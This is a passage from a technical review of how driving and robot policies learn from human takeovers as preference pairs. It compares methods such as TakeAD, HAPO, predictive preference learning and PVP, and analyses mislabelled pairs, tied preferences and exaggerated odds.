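| Imitation of takeovers only | 63.64 | 29.82% |
| Preferences only | 63.44 | 33.18% |
| Imitation, then preferences | 65.85 | 34.88% |

Adding the preference stage to imitation raised the driving score by 2.2 points and the success rate by about five percentage points, or roughly 11 routes. The table has no error bars, and a difference of that size could easily arise by chance. By comparison, a hand-written rule that makes the car creep forward after standing still for 2.5 seconds had already added 5.5 points to the driving score.

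Liu, Gao and colleagues conclude that imitation makes the preferred actions more likely but fails to suppress the undesired ones. That explanation is doubtful for a policy that divides its probability among a list of actions. In the example, the first training step under the usual cloning loss would raise the score of right in proportion to 0.8, lower straight in proportion to 0.6 and lower left in proportion to 0.2. Cloning therefore already lowers the most likely wrong action the most. The preference loss differs mainly in not lowering the score of left, which is an advantage when left is safe.

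Preference training also made ten passes through takeovers alone, whereas imitation made one pass through a large mixture of demonstrations and takeovers. The benefit of preference training could therefore come from concentrating on difficult moments, as intervention-weighted regression does. Ten extra passes of cloning on the same takeovers would have tested this. Without that comparison, TakeAD shows that a preference stage can be useful after imitation, but not that the rejected action caused the improvement.

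After four rounds of both stages, the driving score reached 71.39 and the success rate 40.83%, and a fifth round brought no further gain. The best earlier systems in the comparison scored 64.22 and 35.01%. On a separate set of tests with hidden hazards, the driving score rose from 68.17 to 76.67. The training procedure as a whole helps, but the policy remains far behind its expert, which scored 96.25 and succeeded on 83.49% of routes. Liu, Gao and colleagues attribute the plateau to the underlying model, which cannot tell whether a traffic light is red or green.

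### Human drivers in virtual reality

Fang, Cui and colleagues (2025) used human drivers instead of a rule-based expert in *CoReVLA*. To build their driving model, they first trained a general seven-billion-parameter vision-language model on questions and answers about traffic scenes. When the model got stuck or crashed in simulation, they replayed the scenario for a safety driver wearing a virtual-reality headset, who took over when the situation became dangerous. In each preference pair, the driver's action is preferred and the model's action just before the takeover is rejected. The driver could therefore see the rejected behaviour, but the two actions may come from slightly different moments.

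Training on these pairs raised the driving score from 53.26 to 72.18 and success from 20% to 50%. The scores look similar to TakeAD's, but they come from Dev10, a much smaller selection of Bench2Drive scenarios. If Dev10 contains ten routes, as its name and the round percentages suggest, success rose from two routes to five. The results are encouraging for takeovers as training data. But Fang, Cui and colleagues didn't train a version that only imitated the drivers, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from learning the driver's action and how much from rejecting the model's.

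### Good and bad steps instead of pairs

Xia and colleagues question whether strict pairs, in which a good and a bad action are observed in the same state, are practical for robots. A robot that has knocked over a cup can't return to the earlier moment and try the other action. Jiang and colleagues use shadow mode to get a pair of actions from the same state, but the outcome of one of them is not observed.

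Human-assisted action preference optimisation (HAPO), Xia and colleagues' method, replaces the pair with labels on individual steps that the robot actually performed. It labels the ten robot actions before each intervention as undesirable, and expert demonstrations, human corrections and the robot's other steps as desirable. The operator could watch the ten undesirable actions, as with the steps that Sirius discards. Some may still have been harmless, and an undesirable label doesn't identify what the robot should have done instead.

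The loss builds on Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), a method for language models that learns from single answers marked good or bad. It measures how much the policy has changed an action's probability since the start of the round:

r = log [π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)]

For a desirable action, training maximises λ_D σ(r − z₀), and for an undesirable one it maximises λ_U σ(z₀ − r). Here z₀ estimates how far the policy has drifted from the reference overall, and the λ terms are weights. The sigmoid is flat at both ends, so the gradient shrinks once an action's probability has changed a lot in either direction, whereas the gradient of the pairwise loss shrinks only when the ranking is already right.

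The weights address a problem with how these robot models represent movement. The models turn continuous actions into tokens, much like words. If the correct movement is 10 millimetres, the tokens for 11 and 100 millimetres are both simply wrong, although one would barely matter. HAPO converts the predicted tokens back into movements and measures their distance l from the recorded action. Dividing by the total distance for the training batch gives a normalised error w, and the weights are

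λ_D = 1 − exp(−β_D w) and λ_U = exp(−β_U w)

HAPO gives a desirable action more weight when the model's prediction is far from it, and an undesirable action more weight when the prediction is close to it, because the model is then about to repeat the mistake. HAPO also leaves the gripper out of the negative labels, since the gripper may have been correctly open or closed even while the arm was moving badly.

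Xia and colleagues tested HAPO with OpenVLA, an openly available robot model, on four simulated manipulation tasks. They gathered 50 trajectories with interventions per task and ran 50 test trials.

| Method | Average success |
|---|---|
| Original model | 40.5% |
| Cloning all the data | 39.0% |
| Weighted cloning, based on Sirius | 39.5% |
| DPO with artificial negatives | 37.0% |
| KTO without the new weights | 44.5% |
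| HAPO | 48.0% |

The KTO figure is the average of its four task results; the published table gives 43.5%. HAPO's lead over KTO comes almost entirely from one coffee-making task, where HAPO succeeded 60% of the time and KTO 48%. DPO's rejected actions were the model's predictions with random noise added, and they may have looked little like the mistakes that led people to intervene, so its poor result is not evidence against takeover pairs.

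HAPO was better at preserving old skills. In another experiment, the researchers trained the models on altered versions of three tasks and then tested them on the originals. The original model averaged 39.3%, the cloned model fell to 30.7%, and HAPO reached 45.3%. KTO stayed at 39.3%. DPO dropped to 33.3% even though it also has a reference policy, so a reference policy can evidently help a model retain old skills but isn't enough on its own.

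On a real robot, HAPO inserted a square part onto a peg in 85% of 20 trials, compared with 65% for both the original model and cloning. With the peg in new positions, HAPO succeeded in 55% of trials, the original model in 25% and cloning in 10%. HAPO also led on two other tasks, hanging an object (90%, against 65% for cloning) and putting one in place (100%, against 85%). HAPO beat cloning in all four comparisons, though each used few trials.

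However, the cloning baseline trained on whole interaction trajectories, apparently including the robot's mistakes before each takeover. HAPO might have done better because it pushed the model away from those mistakes, or simply because it didn't copy them. *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, a 2026 survey, describes a simpler method, Hi-ORS, which filters out trajectories with negative rewards and trains on successful corrections. Testing HAPO with the undesirable steps deleted instead of penalised would show how much the negative labels contribute.

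## Extending one takeover to predicted future states

When a supervisor steers away from an obstacle at 25 metres, the car never gets to 10 metres while still heading straight for it. The log therefore contains no takeover pair for that more dangerous state, although a half-trained policy may well reach it when driving alone. Predictive preference learning (PPL), which Cai and colleagues introduced in 2025, fills this gap by predicting where the agent's action would have led and copying the preference for the human's action onto the predicted states.

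### From one correction to five labels

Once a second, or every ten control steps, the agent proposes an action. A predictor works out where the car would go if it repeated that action for the next ten steps, and the supervisor sees the path as dots on the screen. If the path looks safe, the agent drives on. If not, the supervisor takes over, and at every step of the takeover the system does the following:

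1. It stores the current state s and the human action a_h for cloning.
2. It asks the policy what it would have done in s, which gives the displaced action a_n.
3. It predicts the next L states, assuming that the agent repeats a_n.
4. It stores the pair (a_h, a_n) at s and at each of the L predicted states.

L is called the preference horizon. Training then minimises the sum of a cloning loss and a preference loss:

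−log π(a_h | s) − log σ(β [log π(a_h | s̃) − log π(a_n | s̃)])

The first term averages over the states in which the person acted, and the second averages over all stored pairs, where s̃ is a real or predicted state.

Each takeover step yields L + 1 pairs, so a ten-step takeover with L = 4 yields 50. Ten of these belong to states the car visited, and the other 40 belong to predicted states it never visited. The display changes only once a second, so the supervisor saw a forecast for just one of the ten displaced actions. The other nine actions account for 45 of the 50 pairs.

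Copying the pair assumes that the agent would have kept doing the same thing and that the person would have made the same correction in each predicted state. The invented log of the car and the obstacle shows when this works:

| Takeover pair | Where the forecast leads | The copied label |
|---|---|---|
| 25 m: right over straight | Straight at the obstacle | True while there is still room to swerve |
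| 20 m: right over left | Past the obstacle on the left | False once the car is on the left |
| 15 m: right over right | Past the obstacle on the right | No effect, as the actions are the same |

PPL is designed for cases like the pair at 25 metres. At 20 metres, the original label only rejects a safe alternative. If the same label is copied to a state where the car is already passing on the left, it favours turning right, into the obstacle. A short horizon limits this danger. In the driving experiments, L = 4 covered 0.4 seconds, or four metres at 36 km/h, so the real forecasts covered less distance than the widely spaced rows of the invented log.

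### How far ahead to copy

Cai and colleagues analyse the choice of L with a bound on how far the agent can fall short of the human. Write J(π) for the total discounted reward that a policy π can expect, π_h for the human's policy and π_n for the agent's. In its short form, for a small enough β, the bound is

J(π_h) − J(π_n) = O(√(ε + δ_pref) + δ_dist)

The optimisation error, ε, is the agent's preference loss minus the loss that the human's policy would have on the same pairs. The label error, δ_pref, measures how much the stored pairs differ from those we would get if both the human and the agent acted in each stored state. The state mismatch, δ_dist, measures how much the stored states differ from those the agent visits when driving alone. Both δ terms are total variation distances, which are 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap.

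A longer horizon L adds more of the states that the agent would reach without help, which should reduce the state mismatch. It also applies the human's action further from the state where the person chose it, which raises the label error. The best L balances the two. The theorem doesn't prove that the mismatch keeps falling as L grows, and it may not, because the forecast repeats one action while a real agent chooses a new one at every step.

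The proof starts from a standard identity. The shortfall equals 1 / (1 − γ) times the average advantage of the human's action over the agent's in the states the agent visits. Averaging over the stored states instead adds an error proportional to δ_dist. Within a state, the difference in value can't exceed U, the largest gap in value between any two actions, times the distance between the two policies. For small β the preference loss is almost a straight line in the log-probabilities, so its excess over the human's loss limits that distance. Replacing the ideal pairs with the stored ones brings in δ_pref. The full result is

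J(π_h) − J(π_n) ≤ U / (1 − γ) · [√((ε + 4(βM + log 2) δ_pref) / (2β) + βM² / 8) + 2δ_dist]

where M is the largest difference between the log-probabilities that either policy gives to two actions in the same state.

The bound shows the direction of the trade-off, but it can't be used to calculate L. The shortfall can never exceed U / (1 − γ), so the bound is only informative when the square bracket is below 1. With β = 0.1, the value in the experiments, a label error of 0.05 already makes the bracket at least 0.83. In a task with continuous states and actions, a finite log also has essentially no exact overlap with the distributions it is compared to, so both δ terms are about 1.

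The label error compares the stored actions with what the human and the current agent would do. It doesn't measure which action is better, so it isn't a count of false preferences either. The guarantee therefore concerns closeness to the human, and an agent that learns from a bad driver can satisfy it by driving badly. Even without copying, the label error isn't zero, because older displaced actions come from earlier versions of the policy.

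In MetaDrive, the driving simulator from the earlier experiments, success rose as L went from 2 to 4, then levelled off and eventually fell. With L between 3 and 5, PPL did better after 10,000 steps than proxy value propagation (PVP) after 15,000. Cai and colleagues used L = 6 for fitting a nut onto a peg with a simulated robot arm. *ROVE* found a similar limit for a different horizon, the number of steps used to estimate the value of a robot's action. Lengthening it from 16 to 50 steps lowered success at wiping a whiteboard from 80% to 65%.

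PPL can work with an imperfect forecast. It normally gets the forecast by running the simulator ahead, but a simple model of the car's motion that treats all other traffic as stationary worked nearly as well, with a success rate of 0.78 compared with 0.81. PPL also outperformed the competing methods when the researchers added random noise of up to 25% of the predicted state's magnitude in driving and table wiping, and up to 12.5% in nut assembly. These results are less surprising because the forecast covers only 0.4 seconds, and other cars can't move as far in that time as they could in several seconds. Random noise also tends to average out over many labels, which wouldn't happen with a consistent error such as always misjudging braking.

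### Ten thousand steps with a human supervisor

Five students with driving licences and gaming experience supervised the main experiment. They practised until they had completed ten successful runs in a row, then trained agents in MetaDrive for 10,000 steps per run. They were told to intervene only when the predicted path looked unsafe, illegal or different from what they wanted. After training, the agents drove alone in unfamiliar scenes.

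| Method | Human steps | Success rate | Share of route completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert intervention learning | 6,900 | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| HACO | 6,300 | 0.11 | 0.45 |
| Intervention-weighted regression | 5,200 | 0.23 | 0.62 |
| PVP | 4,900 | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| PPL | 2,900 | 0.76 | 0.90 |

Training with PPL took 12 minutes. PPL's lead over PVP is large compared with the standard deviation between runs, which was 0.07 for PPL and 0.08 for PVP. PPL's advantage is mainly speed, since PVP reached 0.857 in its own paper after 40,000 steps. Peng helped develop both methods, so PVP is less likely to have been badly tuned.

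Experiments with a neural network as the expert make it less plausible that PPL's lead comes from better-timed takeovers, which the forecast makes possible by helping people step in early. Every method in these experiments used the same rule, under which the expert took over for ten steps if the forecast showed a crash, a road departure or very slow driving. PPL reached 0.80 after 6,000 steps, while PVP reached 0.56 and intervention-weighted regression 0.33 after 10,000. The expert scored 0.83.

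In tests on robot arms with a neural expert, the methods ranked in the same order. In table wiping, PPL succeeded 80% of the time using about 200 expert steps, compared with 58% for PVP using 2,300. In nut assembly, the two methods needed almost the same amount of expert control, and PPL succeeded 51% of the time, compared with 35% for PVP.

### What the displaced action contributes

Cai and colleagues also changed one part of PPL at a time, using the neural expert in MetaDrive and 10,000 steps in total:

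| Version | Expert steps | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 1,800 | 0.81 |
| Cloning loss only | 2,000 | 0.42 |
| Preference loss only | 5,800 | 0.04 |
| Random action as the rejected one | 2,300 | 0.38 |
| Random action as the preferred one | 2,200 | 0.45 |
| Imitation of the copied human action | 1,900 | 0.36 |
| DPO loss | 1,600 | 0.80 |
| IPO loss | 2,600 | 0.35 |
| SLiC loss | 3,000 | 0.32 |

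The table has no error bars. Runs in the main experiments typically varied by 0.04 to 0.15, so the order of the versions that scored between 0.32 and 0.45 means little. Such variation is much less likely to explain the gap between these versions and the full method.

Replacing the rejected action with a random one, a test the experiments on PVP did not include, reduced success from 0.81 to 0.38, roughly the level of cloning alone. This is the most direct evidence so far that the agent's proposed action carries useful information.

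Using a random action as the rejected one introduces its own bias, though. With a Gaussian policy, each pair pushes the mean from the rejected action towards the preferred one. When the rejected action is the displaced one, this push follows the correction and weakens when the human and the agent agree. Random actions average roughly zero, so rejecting them pushes the policy towards a more extreme version of the human's action, even where the agent was already right. Part of the drop may come from that extra push. A closer control would reject an action that the current policy favours in the same state, as TakeAD does, to test whether the recorded displaced action has any special value.

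Replacing the preferred action with a random one leaves only a signal to avoid the agent's proposed action, and this brought no clear benefit over cloning. The human's action and the agent's proposed action seem to be useful together because the pair indicates which way to change the policy.

The version that imitates the copied action keeps the predicted states but drops the rejected action. It trains the policy to repeat the human's action exactly in each of those states. This did no better than cloning the human only in the states where they actually drove, so the forecasts are not simply a way to get more demonstrations. A copied action often has roughly the right direction but the wrong size. For example, a driver who turns sharply at one point might need a gentler or an even sharper turn 0.4 seconds later.

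This comparison changes the strength of the pull towards the human's action as well as the presence of a rejected action. With β = 0.1, the preference loss pulls a Gaussian policy towards the human's action only about a twentieth as strongly as cloning does, as long as the policy still favours the displaced action. A false copied label therefore does much less harm as a preference than as an imitation target. Cloning the copied actions at a twentieth of the usual weight, alongside ordinary cloning at the real states, would show how much of the benefit comes from the weaker pull and how much from the rejected action.

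The table also lacks a version with L = 0, which would use both losses only at real states. The results therefore show that PPL's combination works, but not how much is gained by copying takeover pairs to predicted states.

### The choice of preference loss

DPO performed as well as PPL's own loss, but its reference policy was cloned from 10,000 steps of expert demonstrations. That is more than five times the expert control the full method needed, and the table doesn't include those steps.

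IPO, or identity preference optimisation, replaces the open-ended push with a fixed target. It penalises the squared difference between that target and the change in the log-probability gap from the reference policy. This prevents the policy from moving further and further past the human's action, but it creates a different problem for continuous controls, where a smaller disagreement produces a larger change. With a Gaussian policy that has a variance of 0.04 and a target of 1, IPO moves the mean by 0.04 / 0.4, or 0.1, if the human steers 0.4 further right than the agent. If the human steers only 0.04 further right, IPO moves the mean by 1, from straight ahead to full lock.

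SLiC, or sequence likelihood calibration, uses a hinge loss with a margin, and a fixed margin has the same weakness. DPO and PPL's own loss push harder when the actions differ more, which suits steering better. This may explain why IPO and SLiC did no better than cloning alone, but Cai and colleagues didn't test this. A different target or margin might have changed the result.

### Seeing the forecast matters too

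The robot experiments by Jiang and colleagues help to separate the forecast on the display from the labels on predicted states, because their operators had a preview but each pair stayed at the state the robot actually reached. The average success rates over their four tasks, with 100 tests behind each figure, are:

| Corrections | Cloning | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Without the preview | 37% | 31% |
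| With the preview | 40% | 54% |

The preview made little difference to cloning, which gained on two tasks, lost on one and tied on the fourth. Ranking improved on every task with the preview, but without it did no better than cloning on any task. On this evidence, comparing actions helps when the operator can see what they are rejecting, even if no predicted states are labeled.

Earlier intervention also changes what the human demonstrates. Someone who steps in late has to undo an error before continuing the task, and the policy may learn these recovery movements too. Jiang and colleagues counted unnecessary recovery movements in 120 successful runs of policies trained by cloning. They found 214 when the policies were trained on corrections made without the preview and 21 when the corrections were made with it.

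### Copying backwards on a real wheelchair

Cai and colleagues tested PPL only in simulation, and their method assumes the expert makes no mistakes. Their project page lists robustness to imperfect experts among the results, but the reported robustness tests vary forecast accuracy, not expert quality. The neural experts failed in 17% of drives and 40% of nut assembly attempts.

In *ChairNav*, a later project from the same research group, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained an electric wheelchair to drive itself along pavements. They argue that copying labels forwards fails on physical machines because real takeovers come late, owing to slow reactions, system delays and the chair's momentum. The error may have begun a second or more before the user moves the joystick, and copying the correction forwards moves the labels even further from the source of the error. They didn't run forward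 copying on the wheelchair for comparison, and they don't describe a forecast display for the user, which is PPL's remedy for late takeovers.

Their method instead extends the correction back over the four seconds before the takeover. It uses the takeover to reconstruct a reference path that the user would presumably have wanted. For each earlier moment, it draws a smooth curve from the chair's position onto that path. The curve becomes the preferred option, and the model's plan at that moment becomes the rejected one. Training combines cloning with a DPO loss over 64 standard path shapes.

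Backward copying doesn't require predicting where the chair would have gone, because the chair was actually in those earlier states. But the user watched the chair carry out its plan during those seconds and let it continue, so some of the plans that backward copying marks as rejected may have been acceptable. The same risk applies to HAPO's undesirable labels.

The training data came from a single user, who took over 1,117 times in about five hours of driving. On held-out takeovers, the average error of the predicted path was 17.3 cm before this training. Training on the takeovers without the backward labels raised the error to 20.8 cm, while training with them reduced it to 16.1 cm. On a 1.6-kilometre route, the number of takeovers dropped from 55 to 28, based on one recorded drive per model. The test didn't separate the effect of rejecting the model's plan from that of the new target paths.

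The wheelchair also sometimes failed to follow the planned path, a source of false labels that a simulator can hide. Users were correcting such failures in 34% of takeovers before Huang and colleagues compensated for drift in the chair's movement, and in 10% afterwards. In those cases the plan may have been exactly what the user wanted, but a takeover pair would still label it as the worse option.

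## When several actions were acceptable

At 20 metres from the obstacle, the car can safely pass on the left, pass on the right or brake to a stop. All three actions belong to the acceptable set, which contains every action the supervisor would have allowed. *From Action Labels to Sets* (Li, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same idea, counting an action as good enough if the teacher would not correct it. But a takeover pair contains only two actions and always marks one as worse.

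When several actions were acceptable, reading a takeover as a preference for the human's action can mislead the agent. The agent's own action may have been acceptable, in which case it learns to avoid a good choice. Other acceptable actions, such as braking, may not appear in any preference pair. Supervisors may also have habits, such as usually passing on the right, and training can make the agent follow them almost every time.

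### A safe left pass scored at −0.14

Proxy value propagation (PVP) labels human actions +1 and displaced actions −1. Suppose that several takeovers happen in states the network can't tell apart, and leave out the TD loss for now. If an action was the human's choice h times and the displaced action d times, the loss for its value Q is

h(Q − 1)² + d(Q + 1)²

The slope is zero when h(Q − 1) + d(Q + 1) = 0, so the best-fitting value is

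Q = (h − d) / (h + d)

Suppose people passed on the left three times. Another four times, they passed on the right while the agent was proposing left. Left gets a value of (3 − 4) / 7, or about −0.14. An action that appears in no pair has no target, and its value in a new network typically starts near 0. A policy that picks the action with the highest value would therefore rank an untried action, such as a small swerve that clips the obstacle, above a safe pass on the left.

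The formula scores an action by who chose it, not by how it turned out. If supervisors prefer passing on the right and overrule proposals to go left, left gets −1, the same as driving straight into the obstacle. Any left passes the agent completed without a takeover don't count, although they are the best evidence that left was acceptable.

The TD loss recovers some of this evidence. It gives every action the car carried out a second target, the discounted value of the best next action. If that target is 0.9 and all the squared terms count equally, the three human passes raise the value of left to (3 − 4 + 3 × 0.9) / 10, or 0.17. Five unchallenged passes by the agent would raise it to 0.41. This may be one reason PVP did so much worse in MetaDrive when Peng and colleagues removed the TD loss, though they didn't measure how many displaced actions were acceptable.

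### Braking, which appears in no pair

A preference loss that trains the policy directly constrains only the odds between the two actions in a pair. If the log contains only "right over straight", the loss constrains neither braking nor swerving into a crash barrier.

Suppose a policy gives going straight a probability of 60%, and turning right and braking 20% each. It keeps a separate score for each option, and training on "right over straight" raises the score for right and lowers the score for straight by the same amount. After each of those scores moves by 1, right has 56%, straight 23% and braking 21%. After each moves by 3, right has 95% and braking only 5%. Braking loses most of its probability even though nobody preferred turning right to braking.

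Cloning doesn't preserve braking as an option either. If the person always steers right in such states, cloning eventually pushes the probability of every other action towards zero. Li and colleagues describe a version of cloning that samples actions from the current policy and trains against them as counterexamples, which can penalise valid actions too. Their own method instead trains the policy towards a set of actions.

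### From a 3-to-1 habit to 59,049 to 1

Now suppose passing on the left and passing on the right are equally safe, and no supervisor would call either a mistake. The log contains pairs in both directions, with the right preferred in three out of four. That split may come from one supervisor with a mild habit of passing on the right, or from two supervisors, one who always passes on the right and handles three quarters of the takeovers, and another who always passes on the left.

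Write p for the share of pairs that right wins and z for log [π(right) / π(left)]. The average loss is

−p log σ(βz) − (1 − p) log σ(−βz)

This is lowest when σ(βz) = p, which gives

π(right) / π(left) = (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

With β = 1, the best odds are 3 to 1, the same as in the log. With β = 0.1, the value in both predictive preference learning (PPL) and TakeAD, they are 3¹⁰, or 59,049 to 1. A small β makes each update gentler, but the policy then needs a much larger gap in log-probability to express the same preference. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives the corresponding formula for DPO, which multiplies these odds by the reference policy's odds.

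If right wins every comparison, higher odds of right always fit the data better, so no finite odds are the best fit. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) show in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that the best DPO policy then gives the losing option zero probability, however strongly DPO is set to stay close to its reference. They warn that small samples make this likely even when the true preference is milder. If the human chooses right three times out of four, for example, four independent pairs will all favour right 32% of the time. In a task with continuous states, the log rarely contains the same state twice, so almost every state has a one-sided preference. Opposite choices can balance each other only if the network treats similar states alike.

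The ratio in the log also depends on what the agent proposed. Suppose the supervisor chooses right three times as often as left and takes over no matter which side the agent proposes. If the agent proposes left nine times as often as right, "right over left" appears 3 × 9, or 27, times as often as the reverse. The best odds become 27¹⁰ to 1, or about 206 trillion to 1, although the supervisor's habit has not changed.

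Extreme odds don't guarantee a safe pass, either. If a Gaussian steering policy has a standard deviation of 0.2, with −1 as full left and +1 as full right, a mean of only 0.22 gives odds of 59,049 to 1 for full right over full left. That mean is close to straight ahead. Cloning the same actions gives a mean of 0.5, and adding the two losses with equal weight gives 0.47. The preference loss therefore doesn't stop the policy from averaging two safe routes into an unsafe one. Avoiding that requires a policy that can represent both routes.

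### What keeps the odds down

For a policy that chooses only between left and right, cloning reproduces the 3-to-1 habit. Adding the preference loss with β = 0.1 and equal weight raises the optimal odds only to about 3.4 to 1, so cloning removes almost all of the exaggeration. But if people always passed on the right, cloning can't keep the policy choosing left, because it also pushes the probability of right towards 100%.

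Training also usually stops long before it reaches the optimum. If the policy starts at even odds and adjusts each score with a step size of 0.1, 1,000 average updates on the preference loss bring the odds to about 51 to 1. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues mention early stopping as a way to limit this kind of overfitting, but the result then depends on when training stops as well as on what people preferred.

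Fresh pairs help more. As the policy learns to go right, it proposes left less often, so fewer new pairs count against left. Suppose the person goes right with probability h, the current policy goes right with probability q, and every rejected action is a fresh sample from that policy. If the supervisor takes over regardless of the side proposed, the updates balance when

(q / (1 − q))^(1 + β) = h / (1 − h)

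With h = 0.75 and β = 0.1, the odds settle at 2.7 to 1. The odds of 59,049 to 1 therefore come from training repeatedly on a fixed set of pairs. PPL is more vulnerable to this effect because it keeps its old pairs in a buffer. TakeAD generates new rejected actions, but it always picks the policy's most likely action, which would tend to keep two equally safe sides near even odds.

Finally, the network shares weights across states and actions. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports language-model experiments in which one update on a single pair also made reworded versions of the preferred answer more likely, while unrelated answers barely changed. In driving, this spillover could let opposite labels from similar states cancel out. It could also cause a false label against going left on an open road to discourage going left on a narrow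 road where left is the only way past.

### Two nearly identical steering angles

Suppose the person steers 0.40 to the right and the agent proposed 0.38. The difference could easily come from a hand tremor, but PVP still assigns a target value of +1 to the person's action and −1 to the agent's. To fit both targets, the value function has to rise by 2 over a steering change of 0.02, a slope of 100. If the agent had proposed 0, the slope would be only 5.

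A smooth network will probably give both actions a value near 0, which cancels the human's +1. If the network does fit the labels, the policy gets a strong push to the right, because continuous-control methods such as TD3 adjust the policy along the slope of the value function. If the person had steered 0.36 instead, the push would have been to the left. Tang and colleagues' PreferenceFlow penalises steep slopes around takeover pairs, which should limit this problem, though they didn't test the penalty on near-identical actions.

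With a Gaussian policy, the usual preference loss pushes the mean in proportion to the gap between the two actions, so such pairs have less effect. A gap of 0.02 initially produces about a twentieth of the push from a gap of 0.40. A policy that chooses from a list lacks this protection. Two almost identical paths among TakeAD's 4,096 options are separate items, so the loss pushes their scores apart as strongly as it would for a path to the left and a path to the right.

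Language models have a related problem, which Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. Preference training can lower the probability of both the preferred and rejected answers, even as it widens the gap between them. In one experiment, they trained a small model on a single prompt to prefer "No" to "Never". The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the answers whose probability rose most. In *DPO-Shift* (2025), the average log-probability of both preferred and rejected answers on held-out examples also fell after DPO.

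Razin and colleagues trace the effect to how the model represents the answers. Each word has a vector, and the word's score depends on how well that vector matches the model's internal state. Training on a pair moves the state along the difference between the two vectors. If the vectors are similar, most of what they share cancels out, and a third word whose vector aligns with the difference can gain more than the preferred word.

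This could happen in a car with a simple steering policy. The policy chooses among three angles, and each angle's score is a fixed amount plus k times the angle, where k is a number the policy learns. The preferred angle is 0.40, the rejected one is 0.38, and the third is 1, which is full right.

| Steering | Before | After k rises by 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 (preferred) | 45% | 16% |
| 0.38 (rejected) | 45% | 14% |
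| 1.00 (in no pair) | 10% | 70% |

The policy now ranks 0.40 further above 0.38, as the label requires, but it usually turns the wheel all the way because raising k favors the largest angle most. A policy with a separate adjustable score for each angle wouldn't have this problem, because training could raise one score without affecting the others.

Nobody has shown how often this happens with takeover pairs. PPL's 4% success rate with the preference loss alone would be consistent with it, but Cai and colleagues don't report whether the probability of the expert's action fell. Gaussian policies can also fail by moving past the human's action, and the two failures would be hard to tell apart from the success rate alone.

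### Takeovers triggered by disagreement

How often a displaced action was acceptable depends heavily on what triggers the takeover. TakeAD's rule-based expert steps in if it predicts a collision, or if its steering differs from the agent's by more than 0.2, a tenth of the simulator's full range of −1 to 1. The steering rule can catch a car drifting out of its lane, but because it only detects disagreement, it can also displace an acceptable action.

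If the agent steers 0.3 to the left around the obstacle and the expert would steer 0.3 to the right, the difference is 0.6 and the expert takes over. The training data then label the agent's action as worse, even though it would have passed the obstacle safely. The threshold keeps out near-identical steering actions at the moment of takeover. But the expert drives for two seconds, and the agent's actions may become similar to the expert's again during that time.

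Liu, Gao and colleagues partly offset this risk by collecting takeovers only in types of scenario where the agent's average driving score was below 60 and collisions were likely. But they don't filter out cases where the agent was driving well, and they don't say how many takeovers came from each trigger. So the gain from TakeAD's preference stage doesn't show how well the labels identify mistakes. Running the same training with only the collision trigger would be a useful test.

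Xue, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations*, compare the two kinds of trigger. They describe a car behind a slow vehicle, where the learning agent wants to overtake and a cautious teacher wants to follow. A teacher that intervenes whenever the actions differ never lets the agent overtake. Xue and colleagues' teacher instead intervenes when the agent's action would lower the expected return by more than a set amount:

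V(s) − Q(s, a_n) > ε

Both values are calculated assuming that the teacher drives afterwards, and Q is averaged over the actions the agent might choose. The teacher also steps in when its value estimates are very uncertain.

The experiments were mostly in MetaDrive, with trained policies as teachers and four runs per method. Under the value-based rule, the agent outperformed weak teachers and the intervention rate fell quickly. An older method with a disagreement rule stayed close to its teacher's level, and its intervention rate remained high. But the two methods also differed in other ways, and both learned from the simulator's reward instead of takeover pairs. The results show that intervening on disagreement can block useful behaviour, but they don't measure how many false labels it would produce.

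Under the value-based rule, the teacher would not take over because the car chose left instead of right at 20 metres, since both are worth the same. The teacher would also let the car drive straight at 25 metres, since a capable teacher could still swerve later, and would take over only when another step straight ahead reduced the chances of swerving in time. That makes the label more reliable but leaves less room for a human to react. Small losses can also add up. Xue and colleagues' guarantee allows a total shortfall of up to ε / (1 − γ), which is 100 times ε when γ is 0.99.

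### Do people really overrule good actions?

A supporter of pairwise labels could reply that people find taking over tiring, so they do it when something is going wrong, not whenever a steering threshold is crossed. The agent's action they replace would then rarely be a good one. Peng and colleagues similarly say that most of their participants' interventions came when the agent was close to an accident or performing poorly.

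But they gave participants broader instructions, encouraging them to intervene in dangerous situations, when the agent broke traffic rules, and whenever they felt they would have driven differently. A participant who follows the last instruction will overrule a safe pass on the left just because they would have gone right.

Even careful supervisors will overrule some good actions, and the share grows as the agent improves. Suppose the supervisor takes over on half of all steps where the agent's action is unacceptable, and occasionally on steps where it is fine. The share of takeovers that begin by displacing an acceptable action is then:

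| Agent's actions that are acceptable | Takeover on 1 in 1,000 acceptable steps | Takeover on 1 in 100 acceptable steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2% | 15% |
| 99% | 17% | 66% |

The supervisor is just as careful in the bottom row, but the agent makes fewer real mistakes, so needless takeovers make up a larger share of the total. The defence is strongest early in training, so a method that keeps collecting labels from a nearly finished agent should give the later labels less weight.

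Peng and colleagues' safety analysis doesn't cover needless takeovers. It sorts actions by whether they violate the person's intentions, then bounds the number of violations during training by limiting two error rates: how often the human's own action is a violation, and how often the human fails to stop a violation by the agent. The analysis doesn't need to limit how often the human overrules a good action, because doing so makes training no less safe as long as the human drives well. But a −1 label on that action is still false, and the proof doesn't guarantee that labels are correct.

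The defence also covers only the start of a takeover. In the invented log, the supervisor took over to prevent a crash, but the same takeover later produced a label that wrongly ranked a safe left pass below the supervisor's action.

### Repairs

The simplest fix is to drop or down-weight pairs whose actions are nearly the same. HACO scales its takeover penalty this way, and its agent never started driving when the penalty was constant. But *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* leaves the pairwise part of the loss unweighted, so it didn't test the fix on the ranking itself. AIM goes further and leaves the agent's action unlabelled when that action is close to the expert's.

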